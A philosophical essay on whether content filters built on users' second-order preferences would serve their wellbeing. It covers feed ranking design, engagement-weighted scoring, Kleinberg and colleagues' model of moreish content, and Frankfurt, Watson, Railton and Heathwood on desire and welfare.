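# Second-order preferences as the basis for wellbeing-respecting content filtering

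## How feeds are ranked, and why clicks can misreport what people want

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a very large stock and sets the order in which a person sees them. Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, X, Netflix and Spotify all use recommender systems, and on a social media app the ordered list is the feed. A feed is also a content filter, because people never see items that rank low enough. Most feeds rank items largely by engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, comments, shares and viewing time.

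People do not always use an app the way they would like to. Someone may spend an hour each evening on short clips and wish she scrolled less. She may mean to learn statistics and end up watching gossip, or get drawn into arguments she would rather have avoided. These wishes are about her own wants, and philosophers, following Harry Frankfurt, call them second-order preferences. First-order preferences are about things and activities, such as wanting the next clip. Brown (2026) argues in *Recommended Selves* that feeds built on behavioural data frustrate second-order preferences by design, and that better feeds would ask users what they want to see. Whether such feeds would be good for people depends partly on how feeds work now and what goes wrong when they follow clicks.

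### From a large stock to a short list

Platform companies keep their systems private, but Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, pieced together the usual design from company posts, employees' papers, journalism and leaked documents. It has four stages. First, in moderation, automated classifiers remove or flag items that break the platform's rules. Too many items remain to examine closely, so a fast, rough procedure picks a few hundred candidates that the user might like (about 500, in their account). On an app built around following, these are mostly recent posts from accounts the user follows. On other apps, a small model picks them, often one trained to imitate the larger model used in the next stage. That larger model scores every candidate, and the system sorts them from highest to lowest. Finally, re-ranking adjusts the order to improve the list as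 a whole, for instance by separating posts from the same author.

The numbers vary by platform. Google says in its developer documentation that YouTube's candidate stage cuts billions of videos to hundreds or thousands, and scoring then selects roughly ten to display. According to Bekavac and Mayer's *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), X's candidate stage gathers about 1,700 posts, and X filters posts both before and after scoring.

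Outsiders can confirm this general design more easily than the details. X has published much of its code, and Bekavac and Mayer traced the 2025 release backwards from the finished timeline to find the source of each decision. They found 13 places where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that the release leaves out. The components that decide which posts to filter and how to rank them were among the hardest to inspect.

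### The scoring formula

For each candidate, trained models estimate the probability that this user will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. They learn from past behaviour, both hers and that of people who resemble her. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Brown reproduces a simplified example from Thorburn and colleagues:

Score = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

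The weights are illustrative and don't come from a real platform. This example compares two invented posts, leaving out viewing time and the penalties. The first is a public quarrel, which the user will like with probability 0.10, comment on with probability 0.20 and share with probability 0.05, so it scores 0.10 + 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.2. The second is a statistics tutorial with probabilities of 0.20, 0.02 and 0.03, so it scores 0.20 + 0.06 + 0.30 = 0.56. The quarrel scores much higher even though the user is twice as likely to press "like" on the tutorial.

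Real weights can favor the quarrel even more. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that the ranking formula that X published in 2023 gave 0.5 to a like, 1.0 to a retweet and 13.5 to a reply. With those weights, the quarrel scores 2.80 and the tutorial 0.40. In August 2026, X published new weights that cut the reply to 5.0. If the other two weights stayed the same, the quarrel now scores 1.10 and the tutorial 0.23, so a user who has resolved to argue less would still see the quarrel first.

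Platforms set the weights in several ways. Thorburn and colleagues describe some platforms that personalise them to each user and others that tune them automatically to raise one overriding metric, such as how many people keep coming back. Platforms also need to correct the weights regularly, because changing the interface changes what a signal means. If designers enlarge the "like" button, people press it more and each press carries less information.

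No real formula ranks by engagement alone, as the penalties for clickbait and fake accounts suggest. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* pointed out that negative feedback, such as pressing "not interested", carried a high weight in the formula that Twitter (now X) published. In a Lawfare essay, a group of writers that includes several Instagram employees objects that critics fixate on engagement and overlook signals such as how recent an item is and how users answer surveys. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the published formulas support them to some extent. It is unclear how much these other signals count relative to behavioural ones.

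### What a filter could aim at

A filter could rank posts by behaviour, putting first whatever the user is most likely to click, share or keep watching. It could rank them by pleasure, which its designers would have to estimate with a hedonic proxy such as an enjoyment rating or a mood score. Or it could rank them by reflective endorsement, favouring what she approves of when she stops to think. These reflective preferences are the usual evidence for a person's second-order preferences, although the two are not identical. The three methods often favour the same post, but sometimes they differ. A quarrel may hold her attention and leave her in a bad mood. She may thoroughly enjoy a run of comic clips and still prefer to be a person who watched fewer of them. A dry tutorial may do poorly on both clicks and enjoyment and still be the item she is most glad to have seen.

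### The case for behavioural data, and its limits

Economists use the term "revealed preference" when they infer what someone wants from what they do. Platforms took this approach because behavioural records are far more plentiful than ratings, as *Agentic AI* (2026) recounts, and avoid the problem that three stars mean different things to different people. Platforms could also correct a poor behavioural measure by adopting a better one. Around 2011 and 2012, YouTube switched from optimising mainly for clicks to optimising for viewing time. One explanation is that clicks had rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, while viewing time better indicated that people found a video worth finishing.

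The same action can come from many states of mind. Amartya Sen made this point against economists in the 1970s, and Brown applies it to feeds. An observer cannot tell whether a smoker lighting up is enjoying a deserved reward or feels ashamed of having bought another pack. Likewise, suppose someone scrolls past one video and stops on the next for twelve seconds. She may like such videos and want more of them. The second video may have caught her eye even though she has no preference between the two, or even though she thinks it a waste of time and would rather have had the one she skipped. She may want neither and prefer something else, or she may have been watching out of dislike. She may also have looked away from the phone because her husband said something. The log records twelve seconds in every case, and a system that learns only from the log will tend to show her more videos like the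 second one.

### A user in two minds

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of what happens when a platform overlooks this ambiguity. The platform in the model aims only to make users better off, and it judges how well off they are by how long they stay. This separates the measurement problem from the more familiar complaint that platforms put advertising revenue before their users.

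The user in the model consists of two decision-makers. One is impulsive and reacts only to the item at hand. The other deliberates, looks ahead and takes the impulsive one into account. (The paper calls them system 1 and system 2, labels that come from psychology.) She meets a stream of items one at a time, and four quantities settle how the session goes:

- *v* is the average value of an item to her deliberate side, for as long as she still wants more.
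- *W* is the value of whatever else she could be doing in the time that one item takes.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that her deliberate side still wants more. With probability 1 − *q* she has had enough, and nothing later in the session is worth anything to her.
- *p* is the probability that an item hooks her impulsive side, so that she moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this property moreishness.

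A session then has two stretches. In the first she still wants what she is getting. It lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each is worth *v* − *W* to her once she subtracts what she gave up. After that she can leave only when an item fails to hook her, so she sits through another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. These bring her nothing and cost her *W* apiece. Adding the two stretches together gives:

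Expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Expected net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *W* · *p*/(1 − *p*)

When she deliberates about whether to open the app, she foresees all this. If she expects the net benefit to be negative, she doesn't open it, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose *v* = 1.5, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, so that she wants five items per visit on average. Now let the platform select for moreishness and nothing else:

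| Moreishness (*p*) | Items seen | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.17 |
| 0.75 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 (a visit would cost her 0.5) |

Between the first row and the third, sessions grow by almost half while nearly all of the benefit disappears. Session length peaks at *p* ≈ 0.714, with 7.5 items and a net benefit of exactly zero, and she quits if *p* rises any further. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only *p* varies, the level of moreishness that maximises engagement leaves the user no better off than if she had never visited. The platform's staff would see a series of successful changes before one of their heaviest users deleted her account.

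Sessions can also lengthen for good reasons. Suppose *p* stays at 0.5 and *q* rises from 0.8 to about 0.84, meaning that the content holds her considered interest for longer. The average session again goes from 6 items to 7.3, but this time her benefit rises from 1.5 to about 2.2. A platform that looks only at average session length can't distinguish this improvement from the change in the table that nearly wiped out her benefit. As the paper points out, even a browser plug-in that re-ranked the feed on the user's behalf would have to favour engagement if it had only her activity to go on.

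Kleinberg and colleagues compare the platform to a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of crisps that a guest has emptied. The guest may love crisps, or she may be hoping that someone will move the bowl out of her reach. If the bowl had held salad, the host could refill it without this doubt. Banning crisps from the party would also be a mistake, since people do enjoy some of them, and most online content isn't so harmful that removing it would be best.

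According to the paper, a platform that maximises session length comes close to doing the best it can for the user if no item is very moreish and all items are of roughly equal value, as in the salad case. If the most engaging feed is worse for her than another on offer, it must either be more moreish or hold her interest for longer while giving her less per item. The second can happen without any compulsion when she wants to learn something and a long series of instructional videos keeps her watching, although one short video would have taught her the same thing.

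Moreishness is also not always bad, because moreish items are often better items. Suppose *v* starts at 1.5 and rises by 0.08 for every 0.1 added to *p*, with *q* and *W* as before. Her net benefit then rises from 2.5 at *p* = 0 to 3.5 at *p* = 0.5, then declines, reaching zero near *p* = 0.86. A platform in this position should want some moreishness but needs to know how much is too much. It can't learn this from session length, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest other evidence. The platform can survey people about the session they have just finished, or insert a reminder to take a break and see how many leave immediately. It can also check whether sessions are getting longer while fewer people visit.

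All these results count only the deliberate side's gains and losses as the user's own. Kleinberg and colleagues are open about treating her deliberate preferences as her actual ones and her impulses as an obstacle to them. They assume this rather than show it, and the numbers depend heavily on it. If the pleasure she got from an item she watched purely on impulse counted for as much as *W*, she would lose nothing by overstaying. Her deliberate side could be wrong about what is good for her, or merely anxious about wasting time. Strictly speaking, the model also contains no second-order preferences. It has two sets of preferences about items, and it bears on what she wants to want only if she sides with the deliberate set.

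### Recent evidence on behavioural signals

The model leaves open how moreish real feeds are, which is an empirical question. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) gives a reason to expect behavioural data to overrepresent impulsive behaviour. Fast, emotional reactions are more frequent than considered ones and vary less between people, which makes them easier to predict. A system trained for predictive accuracy will therefore learn disproportionately from them. The argument is plausible, but the paper is conceptual and has no experiment to show how large the effect is.

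Some of the distortion has more ordinary causes. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026) notes, in a discussion of short-form video, that viewing time depends on a video's length as well as on how much it interests the viewer. Viewing time also includes the seconds before a viewer realises she isn't interested. Engineers can correct for errors like these while still relying on behaviour, and several groups have tried.

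Li and Gao identify a different problem with scoring tweets by a weighted sum. Enough predicted likes can make up for a lack of predicted replies, whatever the weights. Among tweets about the 2024 US election with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of the replies, retweets and quotes on tweets linking to low-credibility sources, compared with 46.4% on tweets linking to high-credibility ones. The researchers then rebuilt X's 2023 ranking in a simulation and tried 2,083 sets of weights. About three quarters widened the advantage of low-credibility tweets. A gate narrowed that advantage by holding a tweet's score down until the model predicted enough replies and quotes.

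This is good evidence, within a simulation, that changing the weights may not fix a formula of this form. It is weaker evidence about what users would endorse, because Li and Gao measured exposure to unreliable sources and didn't ask anyone what they wanted to see. They also class replies as thoughtful because replies take effort to write, but angry replies take effort too. A gate that opens for replies could well let arguments through to a user who wants fewer of them.

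Behaviour does carry some information about satisfaction, however. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) compared viewers' questionnaire answers with their behaviour on the same videos. People who said they were dissatisfied had engaged with the video much less than they usually did, and people who said they were satisfied had engaged more. But the questionnaire asked about the immediate experience of the video, which makes it closer to a hedonic proxy than to a reflective preference. Someone can be satisfied with each clip and still regret spending an hour watching them.

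People's clicks only partly match their stated interests. For 698 users of a news service, *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) found that the category a person clicked most was among her stated interests 77% of the time, compared with 62% when the researchers shuffled the sets at random. The overlap between the full set of stated categories and the set of most-clicked ones was low, averaging 0.23, where 1 means the sets are identical. The researchers interpret this to mean that stated interests capture a person's main orientation but miss the breadth and circumstances of what she reads, so the low overlap does not necessarily count against clicks.

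Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied people whose clicks conflicted with their values. Their 20 participants, Americans aged 19 to 24, said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from sources that the ratings firm NewsGuard scores as unreliable. Most blamed the ranking, which they thought put engagement ahead of quality. When asked to build a feed for an imaginary user, they made feeds that had better sources and that they found more satisfying than one built to maximise engagement. The researchers excluded volunteers who showed no such conflict, so the study can't show how common it is. The participants were also choosing for somebody else, and the researchers didn't test whether they would have kept reading the feeds they made.

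## What a second-order preference is

The volunteers in Kim and colleagues' study said they wanted better news than they clicked on. They may have meant that the feed should show them something else, or that they wished they had different tastes. Only the second is a second-order preference, because it is a wish about their own tastes. A filter that can easily change what the feed shows may do little to change those tastes.

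### Frankfurt's physician and three addicts

The usual starting point is Frankfurt's 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", reprinted in Watson's *Free Will* (1982). Frankfurt uses "first-order desire" to mean a desire to do or not to do something. Someone has a second-order desire when she wants to have, or wants to be rid of, a first-order desire.

One of his examples is a physician who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what their craving felt like. The physician wants to want the drug but doesn't want to take it, and he may even make sure beforehand that he can't. If someone gave him the drug now, it might not satisfy any desire he has.

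Most people who are unhappy with what they want would like a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, and his example is a man who wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. The man must already have some desire to concentrate, or there would be no such desire for him to favor. The physician, by contrast, can want a craving that he entirely lacks.

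A user may say she wants to be someone who watches lectures. If she already has some desire to watch them, a feed can help by putting lectures where she will see them. If she has none, the feed would first have to create that desire.

Frankfurt then imagines three addicts with the same physiological addiction, none of whom can resist the drug. The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. When he gives in, he can say the force moving him is not his own. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to renew the craving if it began to fade. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may feel the same conflict as the unwilling addict, but he has no preference about which desire he acts on.

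Three people who each scroll for an hour could differ in the same way. A feed that cut the hour short would satisfy one person's second-order preference and frustrate another's, while the third would have no second-order preference about it. Frankfurt allows that adults sometimes act wantonly, on desires about which they have formed no second-order volition, and someone who opens an app at a bus stop is plausibly doing that. Users will therefore often have no second-order preference for a filter to serve.

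The willing addict also shows that having the desires one wants is different from controlling them. In Frankfurt's view, he takes the drug freely, but his will isn't free, because the craving would have moved him whether or not he wanted it to. As Scanlon puts it, it is only a coincidence that he acts on a desire he wants to act on. A feed might likewise happen to encourage the desires a user endorses, without giving her any way to change it if she stopped endorsing them.

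### The formal shape

Frankfurt writes about desires, while a preference compares two things. Let A be an evening of gossip clips and B an evening of statistics lectures. Someone with a second-order preference against her own tastes then has two preferences:

- First-order: A over B.
- Second-order: *preferring B to A* over *preferring A to B*.

These preferences don't contradict each other, because one compares ways of spending an evening and the other compares dispositions. Richard Jeffrey proposed modelling the unwilling addict this way in "Preference among Preferences" (1974), and Sen wrote of ranking whole preference rankings in "Rational Fools" (1977). Three kinds of item, say quarrels, gossip and lectures, can be ranked in six different orders (leaving out ties), and a person can have views about which order she would like to be hers. Suppose she now likes quarrels best, then gossip,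 then lectures. She might most want the reverse order, and still regard gossip first, lectures second and quarrels last as an improvement. A survey that only asked whether she was happy with her tastes would miss this intermediate goal.

It is unclear whether someone who prefers gossip to lectures, but wishes she didn't, can be rational. Decision theorists usually treat a preference as an overall verdict that already takes everything into account. If she prefers gossip in that sense, it's hard to see why she would wish the preference away, since it leads her to what she has judged better overall. One answer is that her first-order preference is only what tends to move her, and her overall verdict may be different. This reading seems right for feeds, because a click is evidence of what moved someone and much weaker evidence of her overall verdict.

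*Preference over preferences*, which models the idea formally, defines "preferring a preference" as preferring to behave as if one had it, without referring to inner states. Someone who strictly prefers x to y is willing to give up y for x, so someone who would prefer to have that preference values the act of willingly giving up y. *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* gives the example of wanting to be a person who prefers exercise to indulgent eating. If someone with this wish values turning down the food, locking the kitchen won't help, because it takes away her chance to do so. A feed that silently removes all gossip has the same drawback for someone who values passing it over.

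### What it is easily confused with

A long-run preference is still first-order because it is about outcomes. Someone who wants to pass a statistics exam in June and to watch gossip tonight has two conflicting first-order preferences. A wanton could be in the same position, since Frankfurt says that wantons can reason and deliberate very well about how to get what they want. The deliberate side of the user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model has long-run preferences like this.

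People can state preferences of either order. "I love gossip" states a first-order preference, and the person who says it may never mention, or even notice, that she wishes she loved it less. Frankfurt explicitly allows for unconscious desires and for people being wrong about what they want, so a survey answer is sometimes poor evidence of a second-order preference.

Moral beliefs are harder to separate from second-order preferences. Someone can believe that gossip is wrong without wanting to lose her taste for it. She can also want to prefer jazz to pop only because she thinks it would make her more interesting. That is still a second-order preference, because Frankfurt places no restriction on the grounds for a second-order volition and says that people can form them capriciously. *Stanovich on CEV*, a LessWrong post on the psychologist Keith Stanovich, raises a practical difficulty. (CEV,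 or coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had reflected further.) A smoker who would prefer to prefer not to smoke could easily give the same answer on a questionnaire as one who merely thinks it good to believe that smoking is bad. The post suggests asking whether smoking is in fact bad, but that tests whether the preference would be a good one to have, not which smoker has it.

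Finally, people often express preferences about their surroundings in the same words as second-order preferences. A simple test is to imagine that the feed changes but the person's wants stay the same. If that would give her everything she asked for, her wish was first-order.

### Less scrolling, more learning, fewer arguments

Each of the three running wishes has a version that passes this test and a version that fails it.

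| Wish | First-order version | What a filter could do | Second-order version | What a filter could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less scrolling | "I want to spend less time here" | End the feed after twenty minutes | "I want the urge to keep going to stop winning" | Pick less moreish items, so that the urge is weaker |
| More learning | "Show me more statistics" | Rank lectures higher | "I want to prefer lectures to gossip" | Begin with lectures close to what she enjoys and see whether the taste grows |
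| Fewer arguments | "Show me fewer arguments" | Rank quarrels lower | "I want to stop enjoying arguments" | Hide quarrels for a while and see whether she misses them |

A filter controls what a user sees on the app, so it can satisfy her first-order preferences about content more or less directly. Whether it satisfies her second-order preferences also depends on how she responds. If a filter hides quarrels for a month, her taste for them may fade, or she may enjoy the next one as much as ever.

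People can ask a filter to "show me fewer arguments" for different reasons. One user hates arguments, so hiding them gives her everything she wants. Another enjoys them and doesn't mind enjoying them, but has a deadline this week. A third is ashamed of how much she enjoys them and wants to enjoy them less. The filter would make the same change for all three, but it would at best begin to give the third user what she wants.

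A content filter can satisfy a second-order volition more easily than a wish to be rid of a desire. Suppose a user accepts that she will always enjoy quarrels but wants her other interests to guide what she does. If the filter hides quarrels, her interest in a lecture can lead her to watch it without competition, and she has what she wanted for as long as she stays on the app. If she chose to turn on the filter, this is partly her own doing, so it is less of a coincidence than the willing addict's contentment.

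*Second-Order Preferences and Instrumental Rationality* (2011) argues that second-order preferences do not trump first-order ones, and that they bear on what a person should do only where her action would change or maintain her first-order preferences. This would sharply limit when a filter should act on them. On this view, if a night of watching gossip leaves her tastes as they were, her wish to prefer lectures is no reason to watch a lecture tonight. The view is hard to apply to feeds because viewing may change her tastes a lot over a thousand evenings even if one evening does not. So someone who accepts the argument must still find out how much feeds shape tastes before deciding how much weight to give second-order preferences.

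### Brown's argument that feeds frustrate these preferences by design

Brown applies Frankfurt's idea to feeds under the name "volitional alignment". A person is authentic in this respect when she acts on motives she wholeheartedly endorses. His example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and wishes she were a painter. She wants to be a lawyer enough to turn up every day, but she doesn't endorse wanting it. On this account, a person who keeps failing to put down her phone is inauthentic in the same way.

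Feeds rank mainly by behaviour, which Brown thinks doesn't reveal second-order desires. He concludes that feeds can't track those desires and so foster misalignment by design.

Brown argues that behaviour doesn't reveal these desires, citing the many possible readings of the twelve-second view described earlier. Those readings show that the record is ambiguous, but most of them involve preferences about what the feed recommends, which are first-order preferences about the viewer's surroundings. Brown blurs the distinction by calling first-order desires unreflective and second-order desires the ones we reflectively endorse. Frankfurt classifies desires by what they are about, so a desire to watch lectures remains first-order however strongly someone endorses it.

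The argument still holds after this correction. Brown also quotes an example from the philosophers Nick Schuster and Seth Lazar, in which someone falls for headlines about forgotten celebrities and would prefer not to have that inclination. That is a second-order preference in the strict sense, and her click looks the same as that of someone who is happy to be curious about celebrities.

The inference that feeds are misaligned is weaker. A feed that doesn't account for second-order desires will sometimes fail to satisfy them, but it won't necessarily work against them. A willing scroller gets what she wants to want from such a feed. To show that feeds frustrate second-order desires rather than just overlook them, Brown needs behavioural data to over-represent desires that people disown. He cites research on self-control problems with apps and writing on online manipulation, including a leaked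 Facebook document about detecting when young people feel insecure. Lerman's argument that impulsive reactions are easier to predict would also help him. Together these make such a bias plausible, but they don't show that it affects most users or most of what they see.

People can sometimes infer second-order desires from behaviour. For example, muting a topic or setting a time limit is fairly good evidence of which desires a person wants to act on. But such evidence is scarce because, as Brown acknowledges, many users see little point in the controls that platforms offer.

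A related worry, which draws on Frankfurt and on the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's work on autonomy, is that recommenders may bypass second-order desires by leaving people no occasion to form them. If the next item always arrives before the user has stopped to think, she may never ask what she wants to want. She would then be more like the wanton than the unwilling addict, and a survey would detect no conflict. This worry is harder to test than Brown's claim, because nobody's existing wish goes unmet. But Brown thinks recommendations can also prompt people to question who they are.

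### Watson's objection

The philosopher Gary Watson doubted that second-order preferences deserve the special standing this account gives them. In Watson (1975), *Free Agency*, he points out that a second-order desire is itself only a desire. If someone is torn between the quarrel and the lecture, a wish to be moved by the lecture adds another competing desire without showing that it should prevail. She might not care whether her second-order desires prevail, in which case she is a wanton with respect to them. The same problem arises for a third-order desire, and for a fourth.

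Frankfurt anticipated the regress. He joked that only common sense and "a saving fatigue" keep people from forming ever-higher orders of desire, but he argued that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, her commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson replied that this is arbitrary if it only means that she refuses to consider higher orders. If the commitment gives the desire its authority, then the number of levels doesn't matter, and she could just as well commit herself directly to watching the lecture.

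Watson's own account relies on the difference between desiring something and valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, yet see no value at all in doing it. For Watson, a person's values are roughly the ends and principles that she would say, when calm and honest, make for a good and defensible life. People usually first ask which course of action is most worth taking, and their second-order volitions follow from the answer. On this view, a user wants to act on her interest in the lecture because she thinks the lecture is worth watching.

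In later essays Frankfurt relied less on the hierarchy and more on identification. "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987) compares a person settling on a desire with someone checking a sum. She could always check again, but if she stops because she is confident of the answer, her stopping isn't arbitrary. In a passage Brown quotes, Frankfurt adds that a person who identifies with a desire in making a decision "constitutes himself". Brown also quotes the philosopher Michael Rings, who describes a person's wholeheartedly endorsed choices as expressing her undivided will. Frankfurt later described identification as a kind of satisfaction, in which a person has no interest in changing her condition.

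Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* gives an example that shows why Frankfurt needed more than a hierarchy of desires. Sharon is addicted to marijuana. She has one second-order desire to keep craving it and another to stop craving it, and she enters a rehabilitation programme. Because both desires are of the same order, we can't use the hierarchy to determine which one represents her. Her decision to enter the programme is much better evidence.

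These replies answer the charge that stopping is arbitrary reasonably well. They do less to show why the desire she settles on should have authority. A sum has a right answer, and confidence can be a sign of having found it, but someone may be wholehearted about a desire because she is complacent or because others have trained her to be. In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson asks whether the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a conditioned society, might also have effective second-order volitions.

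A feed designer can mostly ignore the regress. If a user says she wants to stop enjoying arguments, the designer can ask her again in a month, and if her answer is the same, he has little practical reason to ask about third-order preferences. The question of authority is harder to avoid. Her wish might come from her friends' disapproval, much as the people in one of Watson's examples still recoil from divorce long after they stop seeing any reason to. She might also have the opposite wish, if she admires people who relish a political fight. A designer who ranked content by every such wish would often be serving desires with no more authority than the user's others. He needs evidence that she endorses the wish, such as whether she keeps it after thinking it over and what she has given up for it.

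Watson's account also suggests asking users which of these items is most worth their time. This question is easier because they can answer it without a theory of themselves. The answer may be all a filter needs for someone who wants to learn more statistics. But it would not reveal the wish of someone who thinks the political quarrels she reads are well worth reading and is troubled only by how much she enjoys them.

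## Does serving second-order preferences make people better off?

Suppose a user sincerely wants to enjoy arguments less, and a filter weans her off them. She has what she wanted to want, but it is a further question whether her life now goes better for her, which is what philosophers mean by wellbeing or welfare. The argument that it does has three premises:

1. What is good for a person depends on her own attitudes.
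2. Where her attitudes conflict, the ones she endorses count for more.
3. A filter can find out which attitudes she endorses, and serve them.
4. So such a filter serves her wellbeing.

Premise 3 is an empirical claim about particular designs, while premises 1 and 2 are philosophical. Even if all three are true, the conclusion holds only if other things are equal. A feed full of statistics might satisfy a wish the user endorses but be so much less fun that she is worse off overall.

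### Does a person's good depend on her attitudes?

Premise 1 is true if the desire theory of wellbeing is true. The simplest version of the theory, which Heathwood states in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, is that getting what one wants is good in itself for a person, and not getting it is bad in itself. Most of the theory's defenders add that satisfying a stronger desire benefits the person more.

Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good in itself for a person and only displeasure is bad. On their view, what she wants matters to her wellbeing only through its effect on how she feels.

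Objective-list theorists hold that some things, typically including knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. On this view, a feed that crowds these things out can be bad even for someone who is perfectly content with it.

These theories can disagree about a willing scroller. Say she watches gossip for three hours a night, enjoys it, and is glad to be someone who enjoys it. A filter that follows her second-order preferences won't change her feed. A desire theorist and a hedonist may well approve, but an objective-list theorist will think she is missing something. If the objective-list theorist is right, the filter works as its designers intended but doesn't make her better off.

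Philosophy Now's *Preference Satisfaction and the Good* raises a different difficulty. Suppose a woman gets most of what she prefers but is miserable. If welfare is preference satisfaction, whether this is good for her depends on how much she wants to be happy. This is odd, because some very depressed people don't care about their happiness or health and want above all to stay in bed. Such a person might want an endless stream of undemanding video. Second-order preferences help if she wishes she wanted to get up, but depression may have removed that wish too.

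However, a defender of these filters can rely on a weaker claim than premise 1. Even if hedonists are right, a user's considered view of what is worth watching may predict her long-run happiness better than her clicks do. An objective-list theorist could accept something similar, because people who reflect on what they want often mention learning and friends. On this view, endorsement is evidence of wellbeing rather than part of it. The weaker premise is easier to believe, and researchers can test it. But if users got the filtering they endorsed and turned out lonelier and less happy, the designer couldn't defend it by saying that they had at least got what they wanted to want.

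### Do endorsed attitudes count for more?

In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, the philosopher David Lewis (1999) defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Valuing something, for Lewis, means desiring to desire it, and conditions are ideal when we imagine the thing as fully and vividly as possible. If an addict craves a drug but wishes he didn't, he desires the drug without valuing it. A user could find out whether knowing statistics is a value for her by vividly imagining what it would be like and noticing whether she then wants to want it. Few people do this when they answer a survey, and under Lewis's theory they can be wrong about what is valuable.

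But Lewis is analysing value in general, and much of what people value isn't a benefit to themselves. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, notes that Lewis's own ethics gave great weight to honour, loyalty and particular affections. A user might want to care about a distant famine because she thinks a decent person would. If a filter shows her reports of the famine, it serves something she values but may only make her sadder. Premise 2 has to be about what is good *for her*, and Lewis's theory doesn't establish that.

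Peter Railton's "Moral Realism" (1986) comes closer. Railton imagines an adviser who is the person herself, but with full information about her situation and no errors of reasoning. What is good for her is what this adviser would want her actual self to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids instead.

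The adviser's preference is second-order in form, but the real Lonnie doesn't have it. A filter has access only to the real user's second-order preferences, which may rest on mistakes. A user may wish she loved televised debates because she thinks they would make her well informed. If she is wrong, her informed adviser would drop the wish, and a filter that acted on it would do her no good by Railton's standard. His theory supports premise 2 only to the extent that a user's own reflection resembles the adviser's.

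It is also unclear who decides what counts as good reflection. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, observe that theorists usually idealise preferences by adding information, time and freedom from pressure. They argue that choosing these conditions itself expresses a second-order preference, which they call a "meta-preference". Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, and they could reasonably object to a filter based only on what they prefer when they are calmest. Franklin and colleagues conclude that nobody can define a person's idealised preferences without considering her meta-preferences. But they warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order one. This rules out the strongest form of premise 2, in which the endorsed attitude always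 takes priority.

One reason to favour endorsed attitudes is that people can lose the motivation to do what they judge best. In his contribution to Smith, Lewis and Johnston's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), Michael Smith argues that someone who judges an option desirable either has some motivation to take it or is being irrational. He draws on Michael Stocker's observation that tiredness, illness, apathy and despair can weaken a person's motivation without changing her view of what is good. An exhausted user may still think a lecture is a better choice than a gossip clip but be unable to face it. Her click on the clip is then evidence of how tired she is. This is a good reason to consult her judgment about lectures, but it doesn't show that a wish about her own desires deserves extra weight.

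### Heathwood's defence of ordinary desires

Heathwood thinks desire theorists can do without any such extra weight. In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood (2005) defends a theory that counts a person's actual desires, however ill-informed, for things she wants for their own sake. Her welfare is the total strength of her satisfied desires minus the total strength of her frustrated ones. A desire counts as satisfied only if she still has it when she gets what she wanted.

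Suppose a user has one free hour. She wants gossip with strength 5 and a statistics lecture with strength 3. She also has a second-order volition of strength 1, which is to be moved by her interest in the lecture. On Heathwood's theory, and with these invented numbers, the two choices come out as follows:

Gossip: 5 − 3 − 1 = +1

Lecture: 3 + 1 − 5 = −1

Gossip is better for her tonight, even though she endorses the lecture. If her second-order volition had strength 3, the results would be −1 for gossip and +1 for the lecture. But any other desire of that strength, such as a desire to discuss the lecture with a friend afterwards, would change the result in the same way. This is close to Watson's objection that a second-order desire is only one more desire. A defender of premise 2 could favour the lecture with the original numbers only by counting her interest in it at more than a third above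 its actual strength, and it is hard to see what would determine the size of that increase.

The usual objection to counting actual desires is that people want things that are bad for them. Heathwood replies that satisfying a desire can be good in itself and still be bad all things considered. A thirsty man who drinks from a polluted river benefits from quenching his thirst, but the illness that follows frustrates many more of his desires. Likewise, if the user spends a hundred evenings on gossip, she is 200 units ahead of where the lectures would have left her, until she fails an exam in June. If the failure frustrates desires worth more than 200 units, the lectures would have been better for her. Heathwood's argument does not depend on which desires she endorses or what an informed adviser would want for her.

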